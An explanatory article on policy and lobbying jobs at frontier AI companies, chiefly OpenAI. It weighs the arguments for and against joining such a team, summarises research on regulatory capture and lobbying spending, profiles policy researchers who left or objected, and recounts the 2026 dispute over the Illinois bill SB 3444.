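# Working on policy teams at frontier AI companies: influence and lobbying

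## What company policy teams do, and the arguments for and against joining one

Frontier AI companies train the most capable AI models. They include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Their policy teams work on the rules for AI, whether set by law or by the companies themselves. Some people join these teams because they fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and hope to reduce that risk from inside a company. Critics, many of whom share this fear, reply that policy staff mostly help the companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. The two sides often have different jobs in mind, because "policy" covers several.

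### Three jobs under one name

Miles Brundage (2024) was managing policy researchers at OpenAI when he wrote his career advice, and he resigned later that year. He divides AI policy into research, implementation and engagement, which correspond roughly to three jobs inside a company. Policy researchers study how AI should be governed, often with a view to publishing. A second group writes and applies internal rules, above all the safety framework, which sets out how the company tests and safeguards its most capable models. Government affairs staff present the company's positions to lawmakers and officials. They also lobby, which means trying to change laws or official decisions on the company's behalf.

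The boundaries between these kinds of work are loose. In Brundage's example, a "trust and safety" team does a lot of implementation and some research and engagement. He spent his own days attending meetings, writing internal memos, commenting on other people's papers and keeping up with other teams' messages. Much of this work is uncredited, and an accomplishment may be influencing one part of a much larger document, so it is hard for outsiders to judge what policy staff achieve.

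OpenAI's hiring in 2026 shows the difference between the jobs. Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, was due to start on July 6 as head of a new team, Strategic Futures, which reports to the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Ball wrote in *That Untravell'd World*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the team would cover catastrophic risk, recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build better AI), effects on the labor market, and relations between AI companies, governments and society. The team drafts ideas for legislation and works on governance inside the company, so it combines the first two jobs.

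A different group, global affairs, handles lobbying under Chris Lehane. In *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Ball called it "the traditional policy and lobbying operation" that any company would have. Global affairs reacts to proposals from fifty states, the federal government and other countries, while Strategic Futures tries to look six to twelve months ahead.

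Curi (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* that OpenAI's global affairs team hired three people to work on state policy in September 2026. Jessica Schumer, who previously led Amazon's public policy work in New York, covers the Northeast. Caulder Harvill-Childs, who came from Meta and had earlier worked for the speaker of Georgia's House of Representatives, covers the Southeast. Thomas MacLellan handles state policy on cyber defense. Their work supports what Lehane calls "reverse federalism", a strategy in which similar rules adopted by enough large states become a national standard without an act of Congress. According to Curi, OpenAI has already influenced AI transparency laws in California and New York.

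### The case for joining

The fullest published advice on the question comes from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that counsels people on careers with social impact. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024) concludes that "it's complicated." For this review, 80,000 Hours drew on three surveys of people it regards as experts. It includes some governance research and advocacy jobs, and jobs designing and carrying out safety frameworks, among the company roles it considers promising for reducing catastrophic risk.

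The first reason 80,000 Hours gives for joining is access. People inside a company can use stronger models and more computing power than outsiders, they know more about what is coming, and those who write internal rules work alongside the people who will have to follow them. 80,000 Hours therefore thinks a person can do useful work in such a role even at a company that is making the world more dangerous overall.

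In Brundage's experience, policy papers often come too early to help with a decision or too late to affect it. Someone inside a company can know that a decision is coming while there is still time to write something to inform it.

Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that regulation, as governments now conceive it, takes effect when a company releases a model to the public. But companies use their strongest models internally first, and security worries, legal risk or a shortage of computing power could lengthen that period. If AI systems are by then doing much of the research on their successors, he argues, companies will make some of the most consequential choices before release, when the law does not yet apply. Only insiders will have a part in those choices until there is a robust system of outside auditing. Ball had written about these questions at a think tank, and concluded that his ideas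 would stay "hopelessly abstract" if he remained outside the companies. He added in Hyperdimensional that this reflected his own career path and that good AI policy work outside the companies remains possible.

Another argument for joining is that companies sometimes help produce good rules. 80,000 Hours suggests that a responsible company could lobby for measures that reduce risk and set an example for its rivals, as Anthropic's safety framework seems to have done in 2023. The evidence for useful lobbying is thin. It consists of the organization's "impression" that AI companies were instrumental in achievements like the US executive order on safe AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

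The last argument for joining is career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that help a person do more later. 80,000 Hours ranks frontier companies among the best places to build it, and thinks that early in a career it can matter more than the job's direct impact.

### The case against

The review's main objection is that most jobs at AI companies speed up the development of dangerous systems, directly or by making the company more successful, and so leave less time to make those systems safe. 80,000 Hours thinks this applies less to roles focused on reducing risk. Policy jobs include both kinds. A researcher who designs tests for dangerous capabilities is clearly working to reduce risk, but a lobbyist who wins the company a favorable law is harder to classify, because part of the lobbyist's job is to help the company succeed commercially.

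In a footnote to its review, 80,000 Hours raises the objection most specific to policy staff. It says governance staff often do useful work but have a conflict of interest, because their work "essentially involves companies shaping policy" for themselves and their competitors. 80,000 Hours does not resolve the problem in the footnote and hardly returns to it in the rest of the review.

Other objections concern the job's effects on the person who holds it. People's views drift toward those of their colleagues, and people work at an AI company partly because they believe in its decisions. A newcomer who thinks the company takes risk too lightly may come to take it lightly too, without having heard a good argument for doing so. Pay also makes leaving harder. Compensation usually includes a financial stake in the company and rewards those who stay, at least for the first few years. 80,000 Hours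 writes that these "golden handcuffs" keep some people from leaving as soon as they think they should. The stake can also worry later employers that value independence, such as governments and outside evaluators, though not always. 80,000 Hours' newer advice page, *What should you do next?*, gives the example of Jade Leung, formerly OpenAI's governance lead, who is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute.

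Policy staff also face limits on what they can say. Brundage writes that staff in industry have less freedom to choose their subjects and find it harder to publish, because readers may take a paper for the company's official position. The public will seldom consider them neutral, even if it considers them informed. Some limits have continued after staff left the job. Until May 2024, for example, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements.

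Ball joined OpenAI on the condition that he could write freely. He does not need anyone's approval there to publish in his newsletter, on X or in his forthcoming book, and he may disagree with the company in public. The exceptions he listed in Hyperdimensional are litigation, unreleased products and other confidential plans. Kwon told Axios that "we won't always agree on everything, which is a good thing" (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*). These terms are unusually generous, and Ball had an audience and a reputation to bargain with, so a junior researcher should probably not expect the same.

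80,000 Hours thinks it is a weak defence of taking a potentially harmful job to say that someone else would do it anyway. A company that offers someone a job has some reason to think that person will do it better than the next candidate, and if the work is harmful, doing it better does more harm. High salaries and quick hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent, so each additional person adds to the total work done. And a person who believes the work is harmful has an ordinary moral reason not to do it, even if someone else would. It is less clear how far this shortage extends to policy staff. Brundage had the impression in 2024 that senior policy researchers were scarce while junior ones faced many rivals for each opening, so a junior applicant may be easy to replace. Being easy to replace weakens the case for taking a beneficial job as much as the case against taking a harmful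 one.

80,000 Hours also warns against joining mainly to change a company's culture or decisions, and treats such influence as a bonus on top of work worth doing for itself. Internal complaints and resignations often change nothing, and someone who argues badly for caution can make colleagues more convinced that the case for it is weak. The newer page sounds more hopeful. It tells people already at frontier companies, including policy staff, that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon," and cites OpenAI employees whose objections to the company's political activities led to clarifications and commitments. The two pieces of advice are compatible because the first is for people deciding whether to join and the second is largely for people who already have.

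The most practical advice for people who join is to be ready to quit. That means keeping savings, friends and intellectual influences outside the company, and regularly asking themselves whether they could still leave. Ball has thought along these lines. He wrote himself a letter before entering government and was tempted to write another before joining OpenAI. He told The Cognitive Revolution that if he had still been in government when the administration designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", he would have resigned.

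The review links to an article by Holden Karnofsky for ideas about what AI companies can do. In a note on that article, 80,000 Hours discloses that Karnofsky cofounded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The review's overall verdict on the industry is unflattering, but these ties are relevant to its comparison of companies, which cites an outside scorecard that ranked Anthropic first in 2024.

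### Regulatory capture

The conflict of interest in the footnote is an instance of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve the regulated industry rather than the public. Social scientists have studied this problem since the economist George Stigler wrote about it in 1971. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term only when industry influence brings about a policy outcome that goes against the public interest. This definition excludes successful lobbying for a good law and failed lobbying for a bad one.

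In Stigler's version of the theory, established firms welcome strict rules because the rules keep out new competitors. People debating AI in public have often had this version in mind, but most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed using regulation to hold off competitors.

The study rests on 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and staff of think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. Each looked at a table of possible channels of influence and picked out the ones that mattered most in AI policy. The commonest answers were:

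| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Meetings, events and other direct lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money, data or computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting what officials learn | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and prominent executives | 7 |
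| Media capture | Influence over press coverage | 7 |

These numbers are counts of opinions about what matters, and Wei and colleagues did not try to measure how much any channel changes policy. They did not choose interviewees at random, and they approached nobody then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI, so they did not interview the people who do this work. Most interviewees did not believe that industry had already captured US AI policy.

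The ranking is still useful to someone choosing between policy jobs. Agenda-setting came first, and lobbying, the activity most people would worry about, came second. Researchers and people who write safety frameworks do a great deal of agenda-setting. Some interviewees worried that companies' voluntary frameworks and commitments shape how officials then think about regulation, though Wei and colleagues add that this need not be harmful. So a person who chooses research or internal rules over government affairs still contributes to the company's influence on the law. Research may be the more effective way to exert that influence because it looks less like lobbying.

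The same study discusses the "revolving door," the movement of staff between government and industry. One interviewee predicted that companies would be eager to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. Ball's move from the White House to a think tank and then to OpenAI fits this prediction, as does the hiring of Harvill-Childs, who has a background in Georgia politics. Under the two-part definition, capture requires a bad outcome as well as a channel, so neither appointment is evidence of capture.

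In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues identified 27 patterns of corporate capture in news coverage of major AI events. These patterns resemble the techniques of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News stories can show that a tactic exists, but they are poor evidence of how common or effective it is, because reporters write about the striking cases.

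In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested a narrower idea, that companies gain control by overwhelming regulators with technical information. They collected 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 federal requests and proposals concerning AI, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources. They found little support for the view that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. This agrees with the earlier interviews, in which only one expert mentioned information overload. The study did not cover private meetings or the early stage when officials decide what to propose, which is where agenda-setting would happen.

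### What the companies spend

Federal law requires companies to disclose what they spend lobbying the federal government. OpenAI reported $2.22 million for the first half of 2026, nearly double its figure for a year earlier. Anthropic reported $3.53 million, nearly triple its earlier figure, and Google spent about $6.5 million. These figures come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which relays the Financial Times. Google's total covers its whole business, not just DeepMind's models.

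Spending kept growing in the third quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the watchdog group POGO, puts the combined federal lobbying of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million for July to September, up 23% from the previous quarter and 61% from a year earlier. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. POGO's percentages imply about $6.1 million for the second quarter, whereas the company figures in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* add up to $4.42 million, so POGO evidently counts some spending that the other tally leaves out. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

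The sums show little about which policies the companies want. *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic's second-quarter lobbying covered export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues, but a company can lobby for or against safety standards. The federal totals also leave out lobbying in the states, where OpenAI's September hires work.

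### Two jobs compared

Someone worried about catastrophic risk might have two offers from OpenAI, one from Strategic Futures and one as a regional lead for state policy. The considerations in the 80,000 Hours review lead to different conclusions about the two offers.

The review first asks whether the role aims to reduce catastrophic risk. Strategic Futures does, as described. Its remit covers the right subjects, its head expected to spend much of his time with technical staff, and he was to sit on an internal body that decides policy and some matters of internal governance. But the team reports to the chief strategy officer, and Ball has said that he will help set the strategy of a company with competitors. The team also has its own view of what matters most. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, the first post on its blog, Ball (2026) calls the concentration of power the largest and most serious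 category of long-run risk. Someone who worries most about losing control of AI systems would find that concern in the post, but not at its center.

The purpose of the state job is to get states to adopt rules that OpenAI supports. Whether that reduces risk depends almost entirely on the rules, and so on the company. 80,000 Hours says that securing powerful models against theft is probably good whoever the employer is, whereas communications work is good only if the company is. A regional lead's job is closer to communications, though MacLellan's post in cyber defense may be an exception because it concerns protection against attack. A candidate would want to read the bills that OpenAI has supported and opposed, and to find out how much say a regional lead has in those decisions. If the answers are good, the state job could well achieve more than the research job, because it deals with laws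 that legislatures are about to pass. If they are bad, a more effective lead would do more harm.

The two jobs build different kinds of career capital. The research job at Strategic Futures offers knowledge of where the technology is going and a chance to publish posts under one's own name that express only one's own views. The state job offers contacts in legislatures and experience that other technology companies evidently value, since two of the three September hires came from Amazon and Meta. The research job looks better for independence, if the team's other members have something like Ball's freedom. By the review's criteria, it is the stronger choice for most people with this motive, and the state job suits only those who have examined OpenAI's legislative positions and agree with them.

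The comparison should also include jobs outside the companies. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide to where people can have the most impact in US AI policy, recommends five kinds of institution: the Executive Office of the President, federal departments and agencies, Congress, state governments, and think tanks and advocacy organizations. It doesn't mention AI companies, even in a note on other options, which suggests journalism, international organizations and running for office. The guide is about policy institutions, so the omission isn't advice against company jobs. But it does offer a direct alternative for someone considering a company's state policy job, which is to work for a state government. State governments have small staffs with little technical expertise, so one capable hire can have an outsized influence. The same shortage probably makes those offices rely more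 on what company lobbyists tell them.

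## OpenAI policy researchers who left or objected, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's early policy team did most of the jobs that the company now divides among several groups. Three of its members, Jack Clark, Miles Brundage and Amanda Askell, gave an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope* in February 2019, on the day OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model it had decided not to release in full. Clark, then policy director, said he spent perhaps half his time talking to policymakers and others as a "translator." He said companies usually sent someone who understood politics and relied on a technical colleague back at the office, so neither knew enough. Officials found it useful, he said, to hear from one person who could explain where the technology might go over the next four or five years. Brundage and Askell produced much of the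 research behind these conversations and sometimes met officials themselves.

The team also hoped to change how other AI labs behaved. Researchers had held back results before, but Brundage said OpenAI was trying to establish a norm of weighing misuse before publication and explaining the decision openly. Clark compared this to a lawn mower company announcing up front that its mower leaks a little oil. The approach depended on OpenAI being willing to publicize awkward facts about its own product, and several later complaints are about whether it still was. Clark later cofounded Anthropic, and Askell moved there too. Brundage stayed at OpenAI for more than five years after the interview.

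### Kokotajlo and the exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and quit in April 2024. In a post quoted in Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, he wrote that he had lost confidence that the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI." OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

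He gave a fuller account that August in Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). He said that staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect," and that the company's "communications and lobbying wings" had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. Critics of policy jobs would predict this complaint. But the article gives no example of a paper that communications or lobbying staff blocked or changed, so it is hard to judge how much influence they had.

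Kokotajlo also objected to OpenAI's stance on legislation. He said that in 2022, people at OpenAI and elsewhere in the industry planned for companies to test for long-term dangers and promise to act if their models crossed dangerous thresholds. Lawmakers could then use the results as a template. When OpenAI opposed California's safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he called this "in some sense" a betrayal of the plan. He and William Saunders, a former colleague, wrote to the bill's sponsor that OpenAI's objections "do not seem in good faith." If Kokotajlo described the plan correctly, staff had helped write voluntary commitments partly in the hope of a law that OpenAI then opposed.

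OpenAI did not directly answer the charge about publication. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record, thought "rigorous debate" about risks was crucial, and would keep engaging with governments. Kokotajlo did not regret taking the job, though he wished he had left sooner. He thought he had learned a lot and "probably made a positive difference."

He could say all this partly because he had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. The agreement barred departing staff from criticizing the company for life and from revealing that the agreement existed, according to Vox reporting summarized in IT Brew's *Sam Altman says he’s embarrassed OpenAI threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs* (2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, stood to lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo*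 puts the amount he risked at about $2 million, and *OpenAI Exodus* puts it at 85% of his family's net worth. He kept the equity in the end, according to *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*.

OpenAI changed its exit terms within days of Vox's first report in May 2024. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that the company had never enforced the equity provision and that he had not known about it, as Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. Vox then obtained documents signed by Altman and other senior executives, and Gizmodo wrote that these suggested he did know. On May 23 the company promised former staff not to cancel their vested equity. It also dropped the non-disparagement language from its exit paperwork and released most former staff from it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024)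 notes an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to disparage each other. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologized for the distress.

Because of these agreements, silence from people who left before that date is weak evidence that they were satisfied. Saunders resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when asked why. Six months later he signed the letter on SB 1047. Other things may explain the change, but an outsider who assumed that spring that he had left satisfied would have been wrong.

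### Brundage, Campbell and the end of AGI Readiness

By October 2024 Brundage had led policy research at OpenAI and then the AGI Readiness team. In his last role he advised executives and the board on how prepared the company and the world were for more capable systems. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that he was leaving partly because he lacked time for subjects he thought important, and because OpenAI had become so prominent, with so many people reviewing its output, that he found it hard to publish on all of them. He had helped write several versions of the company's publication policy and thought some limits reasonable in industry, but "for me the constraints have become too much." He also wanted to be less biased and to be seen that way by readers, and he had already told executives and the board much of what he thought the company needed to do.

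Brundage wrote in the post that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He was otherwise positive about the company, calling work there one of the most impactful things most people could hope to do and recommending it in "many/most cases." His teams had started OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, and had driven its first several system cards, which describe a model's risks and how the company tested for them. He thought policy research was better done outside the company more often than safety or security work was, but he still wanted people inside arguing for good policy positions.

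Brundage had some reason to be tactful. He thanked Altman and Kwon for comments on a draft, and OpenAI had offered his next project funding, free use of its models and early access to new ones, though it would have no right to review what he published. He had not decided whether to accept. Still, the results he listed are specific, and people take policy jobs hoping to achieve things like red teaming and system cards.

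OpenAI's spokesperson said that independent research would give Brundage "an impact on a wider scale." Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, suggested a less flattering explanation, that Brundage's job had narrowed as OpenAI hired people with long experience of government and politics. Anna Makanju, a former national security official, ran its early outreach to governments, Chris Lehane took over global affairs, and Ronnie Chatterji became chief economist. Meyer wondered whether losing his economists to Chatterji had finally led Brundage to leave. Brundage did not say so, and this remains a guess. The hiring is documented, however, and it left less room for the kind of job Clark described in 2019, in which the people who understood the technology also explained it to officials.

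OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team as Brundage left. The economic research team, which had recently been part of AGI Readiness, moved under Chatterji. The remaining staff went to other teams, and Brundage worked on handing some projects to Mission Alignment, a new team under Joshua Achiam. He did not list the team's disbanding among his reasons for leaving, or say whether he decided to leave before OpenAI decided to disband it.

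Rosie Campbell left after the team was dissolved. She had joined OpenAI in 2021 to help set safety policies for outside developers who used its models, and later worked with Brundage on tests for dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents and the possibility of digital sentience. In her farewell message, she told colleagues that with Brundage and the team gone, she could not see a place inside the company to continue this work. She said that changes over the previous year had "unsettled" her, but that she was glad OpenAI had supported such neglected and "slightly weird" research at all. OpenAI does not seem to have replied to her publicly. She later helped lead Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have welfare.

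In May 2026, Elon Musk's lawyers called Campbell to testify in his lawsuit against OpenAI. She testified that the readiness team had worried especially about "concentrations of power" in a small number of companies (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Dean Ball's Strategic Futures team has since taken up that concern at OpenAI, so the company did not drop the subject for good when the readiness team ended, although the people who had worked on it were gone.

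### Cunningham and the economists

The next dispute involved the economists who had moved to Chatterji. Tom Cunningham, a member of their team who had co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT, left in September 2025. His farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. WIRED, the source of eWeek's story, cited unnamed people who said OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing unwelcome findings, such as evidence on the jobs AI might replace. At least one other economist had also left.

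Other outlets strengthened the message in retelling it. In Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Cunningham wrote that the team was already more or less acting as an advocacy arm. In Futurism's *Closed Book*, this became a "propaganda arm." eWeek's version, which quotes a few of his words, is the most cautious and probably the safest to rely on.

The reporting line is better established. Chatterji reported to Lehane, according to Gizmodo, so a team that had recently belonged to a policy research group now answered to the executive in charge of lobbying. This gave Lehane authority over people whose results could embarrass the company, which is a conflict of interest even if he never used that authority. It does not prove that anyone suppressed a finding. The team's published work includes an estimate that AI could save the average worker 40 to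 60 minutes a day, which would be useful to lobbyists, but people outside the company cannot tell what the team chose not to publish.

OpenAI responded that its economic research had expanded under Chatterji and provided rigorous analysis to the public and policymakers, according to Particle News' *OpenAI faces scrutiny over economic research as departures highlight publishing limits*. In a memo after Cunningham's exit, Kwon wrote that the company should build solutions to the problems of AI as well as identify them. Neither reply fully answers the complaint, because a team can grow and do careful work while its managers still prefer to publish good news. Cunningham now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, where he studies recursive self-improvement among other subjects, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*.

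### Achiam and the subpoenas

Joshua Achiam objected publicly while he still worked at OpenAI. The dispute grew out of Musk's lawsuit, which accuses the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin with a subpoena as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees. Encode had worked on SB 53, California's AI transparency law, and had filed a brief backing some of Musk's arguments. OpenAI demanded all of Calvin's private communications about the bill, according to Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*.

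Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, also received a subpoena. He said it amounted to a request for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee, among others, that the group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring. At least seven nonprofits that had criticized the company received subpoenas, according to an NBC News count cited by Futurism.

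Calvin went public on October 10, 2025, after SB 53 had become law, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Johnston thought the timing had more to do with the California and Delaware attorneys general, who were about to rule on the restructuring, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Kwon replied that subpoenas are a standard way to gather information in litigation. He wrote that Encode had sided with Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. Encode said Musk did not fund it, and declined to hand over any documents. Kwon's explanation justifies questions about Encode's funding, but it does less to explain why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state safety bill.

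Achiam wrote on X that day, in a personal capacity, that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying "this doesn't seem great." He agreed that Musk was "out to get us," but thought OpenAI could fight him with public information and engage productively on a bill like SB 53. He wrote that the company could not do things that made it "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one." Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #15*, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about such tactics. If Adler was right, most policy researchers could not have argued against the subpoenas beforehand, even if their jobs gave them access to other decisions.

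Achiam kept his job after criticizing the subpoenas. Early in 2026 OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, moved its seven employees to other teams and made him chief futurist, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. On July 8 he announced that he would leave on July 24, after nine years. He gave no particular reason, but said that he had been thinking about it for a long time, that the moment felt right, and that he thought he could serve the same mission outside a frontier lab, according to Qin Sheng (秦盛, 2026), in *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职*. The same report says he had worked closely with OpenAI's leaders, including Lehane, on government regulation. No public evidence links his criticism to the end of his team or to his resignation nine months later. It is also unclear whether the criticism changed how OpenAI conducted the lawsuit.

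### Departures as evidence of failed influence

The public knows about these people because they left or spoke out, so their cases do not show that policy staff cannot influence OpenAI. Someone who stayed and won an argument in an internal memo would rarely appear in the news, and might not be free to describe it. Kokotajlo's head count avoids part of this problem because it includes people who stayed. He told Goldman that of roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety, about 16 remained in August 2024. That is a large loss, but most of those he counted were not policy staff, and he did not compare the loss with turnover in the rest of the company.

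Turnover has been high in other parts of OpenAI too. In the summer of 2026 its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year. Johannes Heidecke and Sandhini Agarwal, who had both led safety work, also left. OpenAI was replacing its head of revenue at about the same time, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The company was preparing to go public, and people leave at such times for many reasons.

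The complaints about publication are better evidence than the number of exits. Kokotajlo, Brundage and Cunningham did different jobs and left within about seventeen months of each other, and all three described limits on what they could publish. Brundage did so in a post that was otherwise friendly to the company. Someone considering a research job could therefore ask who approves papers and who the head of the team reports to. Ball got good answers to both questions. But he reports to Kwon, who also defended the subpoenas and wrote the memo after Cunningham left, so reporting to someone other than Lehane offers only partial protection.

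Leaving did not end these people's influence, and for some it may have increased it. Jade Leung is now at the UK's AI Security Institute, and *OpenAI Exodus* notes that Cullen O'Keefe became director of research at the Institute for Law & AI. Brundage leads AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes independent audits of frontier AI companies. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Brundage's part in that is hard to measure, but he can now argue openly for rules that would bind his former employer, and in 2026 he publicly criticized an Illinois bill at the center of one of OpenAI's disputes.

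Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. TIME reports that in 2024 he joined current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in signing a letter that asked for a "right to warn" the public about AI risks without retaliation.

These careers support the argument that a company job builds career capital, but the examples are skewed toward successes, because former staff who had little influence afterwards are harder to find. The job was also not the only reason for their later influence. Kokotajlo became well known largely because he refused to sign the exit agreement when he expected the refusal to cost him most of his family's wealth.

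## OpenAI's disputes over an Illinois bill and a super PAC, 2026

In 2026 some OpenAI employees stayed at the company but objected to its support for an Illinois bill that would have protected AI companies from lawsuits. They also objected to donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a super PAC, a political group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. In May OpenAI disowned the bill's legal protection, and in June Brockman told staff he had no plans to give more. Employees were only one source of pressure, though, and most of the employees named in news reports did not work on policy.

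### The safe harbor in SB 3444

State senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly on February 4, 2026. Its central provision was a liability safe harbor, which would shield a company from lawsuits over "critical harm" if the company met set conditions. The bill defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm also had to involve either someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

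A developer would not be liable for such a disaster if it had not caused the disaster "intentionally or recklessly" and had published a safety protocol and a report. The report, published when the model was released, had to summarize the developer's tests and what it had done about the risks they revealed. The protocol, which the developer had to follow before releasing the model, had to cover subjects such as testing, risk thresholds and cybersecurity, but the bill set no minimum standard for any of them.

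People injured by a company often sue for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Under SB 3444, a company that was careless but not reckless would have owed nothing for a catastrophe if it had met the publication conditions. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that the law typically disregards the defendant's state of mind for highly dangerous activities. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase AI developers' liability, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible."

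The bill also let a developer with a similar protocol qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had asked California's governor for a similar arrangement in an August 2025 letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. The Illinois act would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

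### How OpenAI changed its position

Cunningham presented the bill at a Senate hearing on April 9. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, described it as an initiative of OpenAI, which suggests the company brought him the idea. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer testified in support. She warned of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a federal framework, according to Quartz (2026). A company spokesperson told Wired that OpenAI supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

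Anthropic announced its opposition to SB 3444 the following week. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told Munis that transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." Anthropic supported a different bill, SB 3261, which would have required companies to publish safety and child protection plans and report incidents. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, also criticized SB 3444. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time," according to *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

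In mid-May Niedermeyer sent the Illinois Senate new written testimony, which Transformer obtained. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," she wrote. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety and to consistency with emerging national standards. The company had been "silent" on the safe harbor, she wrote, and "some took it as an endorsement."

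This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill. SB 3444 required a company to publish a safety protocol only if it wanted the legal shield. Without the shield, the bill would have had almost no effect, so it is unclear what else OpenAI could have been supporting. The two pieces of testimony also show what government affairs work can involve, since the same employee had to argue for the bill and then explain why the company had never endorsed its main provision, all within about five weeks.

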